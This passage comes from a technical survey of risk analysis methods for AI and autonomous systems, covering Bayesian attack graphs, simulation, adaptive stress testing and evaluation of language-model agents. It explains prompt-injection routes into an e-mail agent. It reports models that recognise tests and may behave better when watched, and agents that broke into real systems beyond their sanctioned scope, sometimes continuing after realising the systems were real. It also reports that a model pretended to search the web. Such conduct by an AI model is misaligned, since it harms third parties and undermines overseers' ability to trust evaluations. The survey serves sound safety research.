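| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright images have the lowest observed miss rate because most of them come from sunny days, when the camera does well anyway. For any given weather, medium brightness is best. An engineer who followed the observed rates would brighten the images, which Gansch and colleagues calculate would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting images towards medium brightness would lower it slightly, to 5.39%.

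They then compare a fault tree and a network for a car with two sensors. Small or hidden objects impair one sensor, and dense traffic and distance together impair the other. The tree treats these four triggering conditions as independent. In the network, dense traffic also makes it more likely that something hides the object, and the gates are not quite deterministic. Removing dense traffic would eliminate misses in the tree but would reduce the miss rate only by a factor of 3.6 in the network.

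The network also corrects for confounding in the observed miss rates. Misses are 2.5 times rarer than average when nothing hides the object, but keeping objects in view would make them only 2.0 times rarer, because part of the difference comes from the lighter traffic in which objects are usually visible. Gansch and colleagues can also separate the paths through which traffic affects misses. Going from light to dense traffic multiplies the miss rate by 9.6. The factor would be 8.1 if traffic affected only the second sensor, and 1.2 if it only hid more objects. Spending on the second sensor's performance in traffic would therefore reduce misses most.

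Gansch and colleagues chose the probabilities to resemble those of a real system and leave validation with real data to future work. Their comparison shows that a tree and a network can rank safety measures differently, but not how often they do. The results also depend on which arrows experts draw in the network. If the experts forget that traffic hides objects, the network makes the same error as the tree.

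### Attack graphs with probabilities

In a Bayesian attack graph, the nodes are the conditions an attacker can gain, and the tables contain the probabilities that the exploits succeed. In the example of the company whose e-mail agent and workstation each give access to the other, suppose an attacker tries every exploit, and the prompt injection succeeds with probability 0.3, the phishing e-mail with 0.2, and each of the two steps between agent and workstation with 0.5.

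The loop has to go first, since a Bayesian network cannot contain one. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) names this as the main difficulty, because attack graphs almost always have loops. With two systems, the analyst can split each one into two nodes, "entered from outside" and "under the attacker's control in the end". The attacker ends up controlling the agent with probability

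1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.37.

A virus scanner then finds the attacker on the workstation. This raises the probability that the attacker also controls the agent to 0.78, so the company should check the agent at once. Security teams call this kind of updating dynamic analysis, while static analysis is done before anything has happened on the network. An attack tree for the records contains the same steps, but analysts rarely use trees this way during an incident.

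Calculation is slow on larger networks, and *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Lupu, 2016) reports that exact methods scale poorly when they must take evidence into account. An approximate method, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly pass each other their current estimates, reached acceptable accuracy on artificial graphs with thousands of nodes. The tests measured whether the algorithm solves the network correctly, so they could not show whether the success rates in a real company's network would be right.

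### Change over time

A dynamic Bayesian network contains a copy of the variables for each time step, with arrows from one step to the next, so it can represent glare that lasts. If glare continues from one frame to the next with probability 0.9, the two detectors above both miss in two consecutive frames with probability 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.04², or about 0.00007. Treating the frames as independent gives 0.000004, about 18 times lower.

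Time steps also remove the loops from attack graphs, because control of the agent on Monday can lead to control of the workstation on Tuesday and of the agent again on Wednesday without any arrow returning to its start. And they allow the attacker to lose control of a component, which the monotone graphs of the previous section rule out. Suppose an injection gives control of the agent with probability 0.01 each day. If nobody resets the agent's instructions, the attacker controls it on day 30 with probability 0.26. With a reset every night, the probability is 0.01 on any given day. But the probability that the attacker had control at some point in the 30 days is still 0.26, and one day may be enough to copy the records.

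Dynamic fault trees are fault trees in which the order of failures matters. *Radyban*, a tool by Montani, Portinale and colleagues cited in *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), converts them into dynamic Bayesian networks. An analyst can model a learning attacker in such a network by adding a node for skill and letting it grow from step to step, but the growth rate is as hard to estimate as in an attack tree.

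### An attacker's choice is not a chance event

Glare doesn't depend on how the car's detectors work, but attackers respond to defenses. Suppose past incidents show that 70% of attackers send the company an injection and 30% a phishing e-mail, never both. With the success rates above, an attack works with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27. The company then installs a filter that cuts the injection's success rate to 0.05. The network still assumes that 70% of attackers use the injection, so it predicts 0.095. If attackers notice the filter, they will all switch to phishing, and the true probability will be 0.2.

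The observed 70% was accurate until the company intervened. Adding a causal arrow from "filter installed" to "attacker's choice" would fix the network, but the table for "attacker's choice" would then need probabilities for how attackers react to a filter they have never encountered.

An influence diagram calculates the reaction instead. It is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node, one for decisions and one for how much the decision-maker values each result. A decision node has no probabilities. The calculation picks the option with the highest expected value, here phishing. Arrows into a decision node show what the attacker knows when deciding, for instance whether the archive's door code worked when the decision is about the keycard. *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams* (Shachter and Bertrand, 2013) used influence diagrams to extend fault trees so that leaves could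 depend on each other.

An ordinary influence diagram has one decision maker. If the company also adapts, each side's best choice depends on the other's, so the analyst needs a game. Aslanyan and colleagues, for example, derive stochastic games from attack-defense trees. The analyst must also know what the attacker values, which is not obvious for attackers like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

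### Where the numbers come from

A node with n yes/no parents has a probability table with 2ⁿ rows. Graubohm and colleagues found loss scenarios for a driverless car with up to 14 possible triggering conditions, and a table for 14 conditions has 16,384 rows. The soft OR gate that Portinale and Bobbio use needs only one number per parent and sometimes a leak probability, so at most 15 numbers here. It assumes that each condition acts on its own. Wet asphalt that reflects a low sun may be far more dangerous than the rain and the sun separately, and this gate would understate that danger.

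Assuming independence is also appealing in larger models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, that five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which the report considers rarely justified. An analyst can therefore adopt a network to represent dependence and then leave most of it out for lack of data.

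Expert estimates fill the gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, suggests how to combine them with data. The analyst treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary trials, with more trials for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert puts the success rate of AI-written phishing at 0.2 with a weight of ten trials, and the company then observes 3 successes in 30 real attempts, the new estimate is (2 + 3) / (10 + 30) = 0.125. The expert's estimate soon matters less as real attempts accumulate, but without any data the result depends entirely on it.

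### Estimating the risk of cyber misuse

The most detailed application to advanced AI so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the non-profit SaferAI of how much more damage criminals and spies do when they have AI to help them. It models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, as Bayesian networks. Annual damage is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack.

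The nodes without parents are scores on two tests of hacking ability. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. A better score changes the attacker's chance of success at each stage of the attack and may also change the number of attackers or the damage. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, such as getting in, gaining privileges and moving to other machines.

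Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees because a tree describes one particular network, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. Their own model is still close to a tree. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, which is an AND gate with conditional probabilities, and some stages contain OR gates over alternative techniques. The main difference is that their model includes shared benchmark scores, which a tree would lack.

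No data link benchmark scores to real damage, so the researchers relied on expert estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The exercise covered a single scenario, in which criminals use ransomware against a small company. The scenario has ten factors, and the experts estimated each factor for five levels of AI capability, defined by how hard a benchmark task the AI system could solve. Each expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the true value lay between them. The group then discussed its disagreements in an online workshop, and everyone estimated again.

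Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and Claude answered, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply through the network, and the human estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's. Similar probabilities are therefore weak evidence that the damage estimates will be similar if those estimates depend as much on the quantities.

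AI with the abilities of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges those experts gave, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes. The second reason is a side effect of the method, so it isn't evidence about how AI affects spies. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They present them as a starting point for argument, since an expert who disagrees can say which number is wrong.

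The network also cannot update the probability of one stage from evidence about another, as Bayesian networks usually can. To keep the number of estimates down, the researchers asked only for each stage's chance of success given that the previous stage had succeeded. Those estimates are enough to calculate the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but a company that has discovered an intruder could not use the network to work out what else the intruder has probably done.

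Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not cover entirely new types of attack, because there is no earlier frequency to adjust. The baseline for familiar attacks is also getting harder to establish. In each scenario, it is the damage that attackers would do without AI, and most of the data behind it date from before attackers used AI widely. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues expect such a baseline to become unreliable as AI becomes part of ordinary operations, often without anyone recording it. Researchers may then be able to measure what AI adds only by recruiting people and comparing their performance with and without it.

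## Simulation-based analysis

In simulation-based analysis, the analyst builds a model of the system's surroundings, such as a road with pedestrians or an inbox and a database, runs the real software there many times, and looks for runs that end in harm. Trees, attack graphs and Bayesian networks require someone to write down the causes beforehand, but simulation does not.

The analyst still has to supply the simulator, a definition of harm that a program can check, and a probability for everything that varies, such as the weather or a pilot's next turn, but the system under test can stay a black box. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a simulator only has to produce the next state from the current one, so it can contain large models and the actual software. Simulation therefore suits the systems that were hard to divide into leaves, such as a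 car run by several neural networks or an agent that can call its tools in any order.

Harm can also be hard to define. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can fully define correct driving, since a car may have good reason to run a red light when an out-of-control truck approaches from behind. The paper instead records the shortest time to collision in each simulated trip and estimates how often it falls below a threshold.

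### What clean runs prove

The simplest method is to draw the conditions of each run at random, with the same frequencies as in real life, and count the runs that end in harm. If 6 out of 300 runs end in harm, the estimated failure rate is 2%. Often no runs end in harm, and the analyst has to decide how much that shows about the failure rate.

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

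(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or higher would produce that result less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound falls slowly, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million clean runs. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million kilometres, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 300 million kilometres without a death to show that it was safer. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) also put the distance needed to show that a system matches human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and add that a software change can require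 new evidence. This is a main reason for testing in simulators, where many runs can take place at once.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the simulator and the software behave identically every time. The analyst then has only 30 distinct runs, and the bound is about 10%.

### An attacker who picks the inputs

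The failure rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

p = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × (1 if x causes harm, 0 if not).

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from P and needs only one that causes harm, so a bound on the share of harmful inputs doesn't limit the attacker's success rate. Suppose the company's e-mail agent obeys hidden instructions only if they use a certain phrasing, which one ordinary e-mail in a million happens to contain. A test with 300 ordinary e-mails will come out clean 99.97% of the time, and the bound of 1% is correct for ordinary e-mail. But an attacker who knows the phrasing will use it in every message and succeed every time.

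Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt can succeed where known attacks fail, so testing with known attacks instead of ordinary e-mails doesn't solve the problem. The formula does apply if each run is one attacker's entire attempt. If 300 independently recruited people each spend a day adapting their attacks to the agent and all of them fail, then fewer than about 1% of such people would succeed in a day. This is useful to know, but the test is expensive, and the estimate no longer holds once somebody publishes a better attack method.

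### Importance sampling

Random sampling wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. If a failure has probability p, the relative error of an estimate from n runs is about 1/√(pn). *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 1% relative error takes 10 million runs.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If the analyst draws conditions from a distribution Q instead of the real distribution P, each harmful run counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures instead of one. The average over all runs still equals p, because

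sum of P(x) × harm(x) = sum of Q(x) × harm(x) × P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose there is fog on one trip in 1,000, and a car crashes on one foggy trip in ten and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.0001, and 10,000 ordinary runs would contain one crash on average. The analyst instead puts fog in half of the runs. Each foggy run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Of the 5,000 foggy runs, about 500 end in a crash, so the estimate is

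500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001.

Its relative error is about 4%. Random sampling would need more than five million runs to do as well.

The best sampling distribution Q would produce only harmful runs, in their real proportions. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that constructing it requires already knowing the probability of the event. In practice, people or algorithms guess which conditions are dangerous, and a wrong guess can make the results badly misleading.

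Suppose a fallen load also lies on the road on one trip in 1,000, and the car crashes on one in ten of those trips. The true rate is now 0.0002. An analyst who makes only the fog more common will see about ten fallen loads in 10,000 runs, five of them in clear weather. About six times out of ten, none of those five ends in a crash, and the estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true value, with a reported error of only about 4%. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) therefore trains its sampling methods to cover several kinds of failure at once. The method still depends on a person or an algorithm having found each kind.

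### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing (AST), an adversary controls everything in the simulator that the analyst has made random, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. It learns by trial and error which choices cause the system to fail. Lee and colleagues call these choices disturbances.

Finding just any failure would be easy and of little use. A car coming the other way can always swerve across the line at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid it. The adversary therefore looks for the failure that is most likely to happen. If sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ is the disturbance, and E is the set of states that count as failures, its objective is

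maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₖ₋₁ | sₖ₋₁), subject to sₖ ∈ E.

A learning algorithm needs a reward, so Lee and colleagues turn the objective into one:

- at each step, the adversary receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is more negative for less likely disturbances;
- if the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus;
- if the run ends without failure, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing, for example the closest distance between two aircraft.

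Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary with the highest total has found the most likely failure. Suppose one failure takes two disturbances with probability 0.01 each, and another takes four with probability 0.2 each. The totals are −9.2 and −6.4, so the adversary selects the second, which is 16 times as likely.

The rewards must be in the right proportion. A harmless run with four ordinary disturbances, each with probability 0.9, has a total log-probability of −0.4. If the bonus is 0 and the penalty for missing a failure is only 3, the harmless run scores −3.4, which beats both failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that such rewards can lead an adversary to take only likely actions and never find a failure. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian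 who is crossing the road. Without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, their algorithm found failures in scenarios where other learning methods found none.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state. Their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near-collision, in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

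The adversary found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. An analyst who relied on random sampling alone would have missed failures that a determined search finds.

The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, with the adversary steering the aircraft from there, so it is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues also cite a random sample of about six million simulated encounters, in which a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for the older system, TCAS. For the 82 encounters in which the search found no near-collision, they cannot tell whether one was impossible or the search missed it.

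In several of the near-collisions, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the first instruction, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one. Some of the failures with three aircraft occurred because the systems coordinate in pairs, which could leave all three with conflicting messages, a problem the developers already knew about. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and found that a neural-network adversary finds more likely failures than the search used for aircraft, with less computation.

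### A small car in two rooms

The results of all these methods hold for the simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured how well such results carry over to a real vehicle, a small-scale car on indoor tracks. The study's 311 test executions included 126 drives by one of two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor, a route planner and separate control software.

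The researchers ran each course in a simulator, with the real car, and in two mixtures of both. In the first mixture, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the second, they added virtual objects to the real car's own sensor data. On an easy course, neither system failed in any setting. The table gives the number of failed drives on the harder courses, where a failure means leaving the road or hitting an obstacle.

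| System and course | Real car | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

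The simulator produced five failures that never happened on the real track and missed seven that did. From the eight simulated runs without a failure in the second row, an analyst could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 31%, but the real car failed half the time. The statistics were correct for the simulator, but its sensor data were too perfect. The researchers confirmed this by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, after which the real car completed all eight drives.

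The simulated car also turned left in a circle 45% smaller than the real car's, but errors in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than errors in how it moved. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced every failure count in the table. But this method needs a real car, so nobody can run it a million times. The counts are small and come from a model car in a room, not a full-size car in traffic, so we can't infer from them how often simulators of full-size cars mislead.

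Other studies seldom answer that question. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues surveyed 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving and found that 94% reported some measurement or validation. Only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as both image realism and the car's behaviour, and even these do not show whether a given discrepancy changes a test's verdict. In aviation, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes test flights with scripted encounters, flown partly to check the simulators. These flights provide engineering data and are not meant to prove that the system meets its safety requirements.

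### Agents with simulated tools

Simulation results for a software agent may not carry over to other settings. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two language models in a simulated environment for financial transactions, using 1,500 generated scenarios with fixed rules. The models followed the rules perfectly when they could only answer in text. When they had tools to carry out the transactions, with the same prompts and rules, they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases, even though nobody was trying to trick them. By the 3/n formula, 1,500 runs without a violation imply a failure rate below 0.2%, but only for the text setting. The 85% figure comes from artificial scenarios, so it doesn't predict how often an agent would break the rules at a real bank.

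In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared simulated behaviour with real use. They had access to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut real conversations off after a user's message, let a new model write the next reply, and had another model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same checks to real replies.

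Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without these no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

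Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of tool calls, which depend on files and services outside the conversation and can change them. Recreating those files and services is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent.

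The invented environment was unconvincing on its own. A third model, asked which of two endings was real, picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at that moment, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also reran sessions with the model that originally produced them and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is a fairly easy check, because the same model will often make the same calls, and the recorded responses fit those calls. The recordings help less when a new model takes a different path.

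Less elaborate simulations usually replace the tools with stand-ins. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents that runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The test caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. But tools that would change anything return made-up responses, so the test cannot reveal side effects. In the booking platform described earlier, a stand-in would return a success message for the cancellation, and the test would not reveal the refunds to customers who had already paid.

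The reported number of failures also depends on the judge. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compared language models' verdicts with those of human reviewers and found that the models overestimated failure rates because they counted tool errors and login problems as failures by the agent.

### Scenarios outside the model

Random sampling, importance sampling and AST all need a probability for each disturbance. If the analyst's model assigns a situation zero probability, random sampling never draws it, importance weighting cannot recover it, and the AST adversary cannot choose it. Uber's software assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. A simulator built on the same assumption would never have produced the Tempe crash, however many trips it ran, and so would not have revealed the flaw.

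Simulation generates combinations of events that nobody wrote down. Lee and colleagues found that near-collisions rarely had a single cause, and that a turn, a badly timed climb and the pilot's delay could together produce one. An analyst could have listed all three without thinking to join them with an AND gate. But the simulator in this study had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed warnings after a fixed delay, so it couldn't produce a failure caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored a warning.

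*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates simulated environments for testing language-model agents and covers 16 kinds of risk. Its developers acknowledge that it cannot cover every failure or fully reproduce ambiguous situations and unreliable tools. Williams and colleagues avoid inventing scenarios by reusing conversations people had with an earlier model, but people may ask a more capable model for other things. Even if people's requests stay the same, a sample can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

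### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump on a test bench, a language model may notice that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Often the format alone, such as an exam-style question, was enough for it to recognise a test. In 62% to 76% of runs in tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 also reasoned unprompted about how it was being supervised, compared with 0.12% in real use.

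If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, clean test runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a session as a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test runs, about three in 300 will go unrecognised, and there is a 74% chance that all 300 will be clean. The 3/n bound would then put its rate of misbehaviour below 1%. If it mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, its actual rate in real use will be 9.5%.

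Models that can recognise a test don't necessarily act on that recognition, and the evidence that they do is weaker. In the tests for misalignment, the models' reasoning about being tested was judged to influence their decisions more often than in simulated deployments. Reusing real conversations helps a good deal, bringing all three of the researchers' measures of test recognition to within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. However, two of the measures rely on reading the model's reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without writing it down.

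### Test environments that leak

In 2026, models also made the opposite mistake, taking real systems for part of a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models got into real systems at three organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that provided the tests. For most of each run, the models assumed the systems they had found were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that they were real, while the newest stopped.

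The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in the tests described in its *Incident Report*, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. AISI wanted to know what the models could do under realistic conditions, and had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious attempts failed, one of them because a person refused to accept a malicious software change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

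Larger samples increase this risk. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. An analyst who wanted to show that a failure rate was below one in 100,000 would need 300,000 runs without a failure, and at Anthropic's rate about 13 of them would reach real systems. Better containment should lower that rate, and both organisations have announced tighter controls and closer monitoring. But cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic and probably easier for a model to recognise.

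A leak can also undermine the statistics. According to AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. The runs were therefore no longer independent, and the 3/n formula requires independence.

### Failures without an explanation

A simulation records what happened second by second but does not identify which turn was decisive. Lee and colleagues had to sort their near-collisions by hand to find out what they had in common. A minimal cut set, by contrast, contains only the conditions that together cause the failure.

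The analyst can look for the cause of a failure by changing one thing and rerunning the scenario. When the driving study gave the planner exact obstacle positions, the failures disappeared. The published facts don't establish whether keeping the pedestrian's tracking history would have prevented the Tempe crash, but a faithful simulator of Uber's car could. This method only tests explanations that someone has already thought of.

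A simulation that finds no harm also gives a reviewer nothing to check for omissions. If the simulator omits a tool that can send data out, no run will leak data through it, and the results will look the same as those of an agent that cannot leak. In a tree, a reviewer can look at an OR gate, ask whether there is another way for data to leave the company, and compare the branches with the system's connections. The tree may still be incomplete, but the reviewer can see what its author considered. Formal verification can rule out harm, but only within a model small enough to search exhaustively, like the calendar agent with three tools that Doshi and colleagues checked. Lee and colleagues note that for larger systems, researchers usually have to simplify the model or check only part of the system.

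## Comparing the methods and using them together

The table compares trees with the four alternatives. Its third column refers to the assumptions behind the tree calculation: steps fixed in advance, one stable number per leaf, independent yes/no leaves, and a complete list of leaves.

| Method | Inputs needed | Assumptions it drops | What it computes | What remains unhandled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
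| Attack trees and fault trees | a top event, knowledge of its causes, numbers for the leaves if wanted | none | minimal cut sets, probabilities, the cheapest attack | conditional plans, changing numbers, missing branches |
| Attack graphs | system configuration, exploit templates, the attacker's starting point | fixed steps | every path that the facts and rules allow | missing templates, routes that no scanner records, such as bribery |
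| Bayesian networks | variables, arrows, probability tables | independent yes/no leaves | the probability of any event, given the evidence so far | attackers who respond to defenses, variables nobody included |
| STPA | losses, hazards, a diagram of who controls what | the first three, since it uses neither fixed steps nor numbers | unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, without probabilities | how likely each scenario is, hazards nobody supplied |
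| Simulation | a simulator, a check for harm, probabilities for whatever varies | fixed steps, independent yes/no leaves | a failure rate or an upper bound on it, and examples of failures | whatever the simulator omits, systems that behave differently in tests |

Numbers that change over time are a partial exception, because dynamic Bayesian networks and simulators can represent them if the analyst knows how they change. Every method needs a complete list of some kind, though some lists are easier to complete than others. Only experiments can show which method leads people to overlook the least.

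### Experiments with people

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst goes through the parts one by one and records how each could fail and what would follow. Working in three groups of seven, 21 students analysed a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and TCAS, the older of the two aircraft collision warning systems in the previous section. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training and two hours of work per method. The group then handed in a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

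| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA took a third longer than fault trees but produced almost twice as many requirements, or about 45% more per minute. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but they are based on nine lists of requirements, three per method.

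Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row recall, which usually means the share of everything there was to find. Nobody knew that total here, so they divided the length of each list by the total reported across all three methods. The three shares add up to exactly 100%. The sum would be higher if the same requirement had been found with two methods and counted once in the total. So either no two groups found the same requirement, or the total includes duplicates. In the first case, the methods complement each other and an analyst should use all three. In the second, the row shows only which lists were longest. The second row may also favour STPA, because the researchers sorted the requirements partly by Leveson's own classification of control flaws.

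The earlier experiments they review compared versions of fault trees and had 7 to 27 participants. One suggested that component fault trees, which Zeller later extended to include deficiencies, help inexperienced analysts. They also describe a case study in which Leveson's team applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aerospace industry's standard process had missed, mainly in software, human factors and operations. The case study is weaker evidence than an experiment because the team was testing its own method.

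Other studies test how well people read a finished diagram. *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (Gerritse, 2026) summarises one in which Harjinder Lallie and colleagues questioned people about attack scenarios drawn as attack graphs or fault trees. People generally understood the scenarios better from the graphs, which used a notation the researchers had adapted. Lallie, Debattista and Bal later surveyed more than 180 attack trees and attack graphs and found no standard way of drawing either, so a result for one notation may not hold for another.

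Gerritse's own study avoided one weakness of such comparisons by using a program to convert an attack-defense tree into a graph, so that both diagrams contained the same attacks. The 36 participants were mainly students, friends, relatives and their colleagues. Of these, 29 thought the tree made the attacker's goal easier to identify, though almost everyone identified it correctly from either diagram. In the most complex scenario, participants found a more complete set of attack paths with the graph, even though many still preferred the tree. They did better with the graph partly because the program had already worked out the paths and drawn each one separately, so they only had to follow them.

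Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* that advocates of attack-defense trees cite understandability as a reason for the notation's success, but that nobody had evaluated it. Participants in their user study found the trees useful and intended to use them, but this doesn't show that they would find more attacks with them.

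These studies are small, and none of Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's three systems had a learned component. The closest evidence for AI systems is Jung and colleagues' test of their tool graph. A study of car security, described below, compares attack trees written by language models with those written by experts.

### Test results on the leaves

Analysts can also combine the methods. The simplest combination keeps the tree and replaces guessed leaf values with test results. Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, explains how to do this for an AI agent. (Schneider is a security consultant, not the Schneier of the safe example.) In his example, an attacker's e-mail must get past five sets of controls:

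- a scan of incoming mail;
- a filter for text from untrusted sources;
- a classifier that notices when the agent departs from its task;
- limits on which tools each task may use;
- a check on outgoing mail, with human approval.

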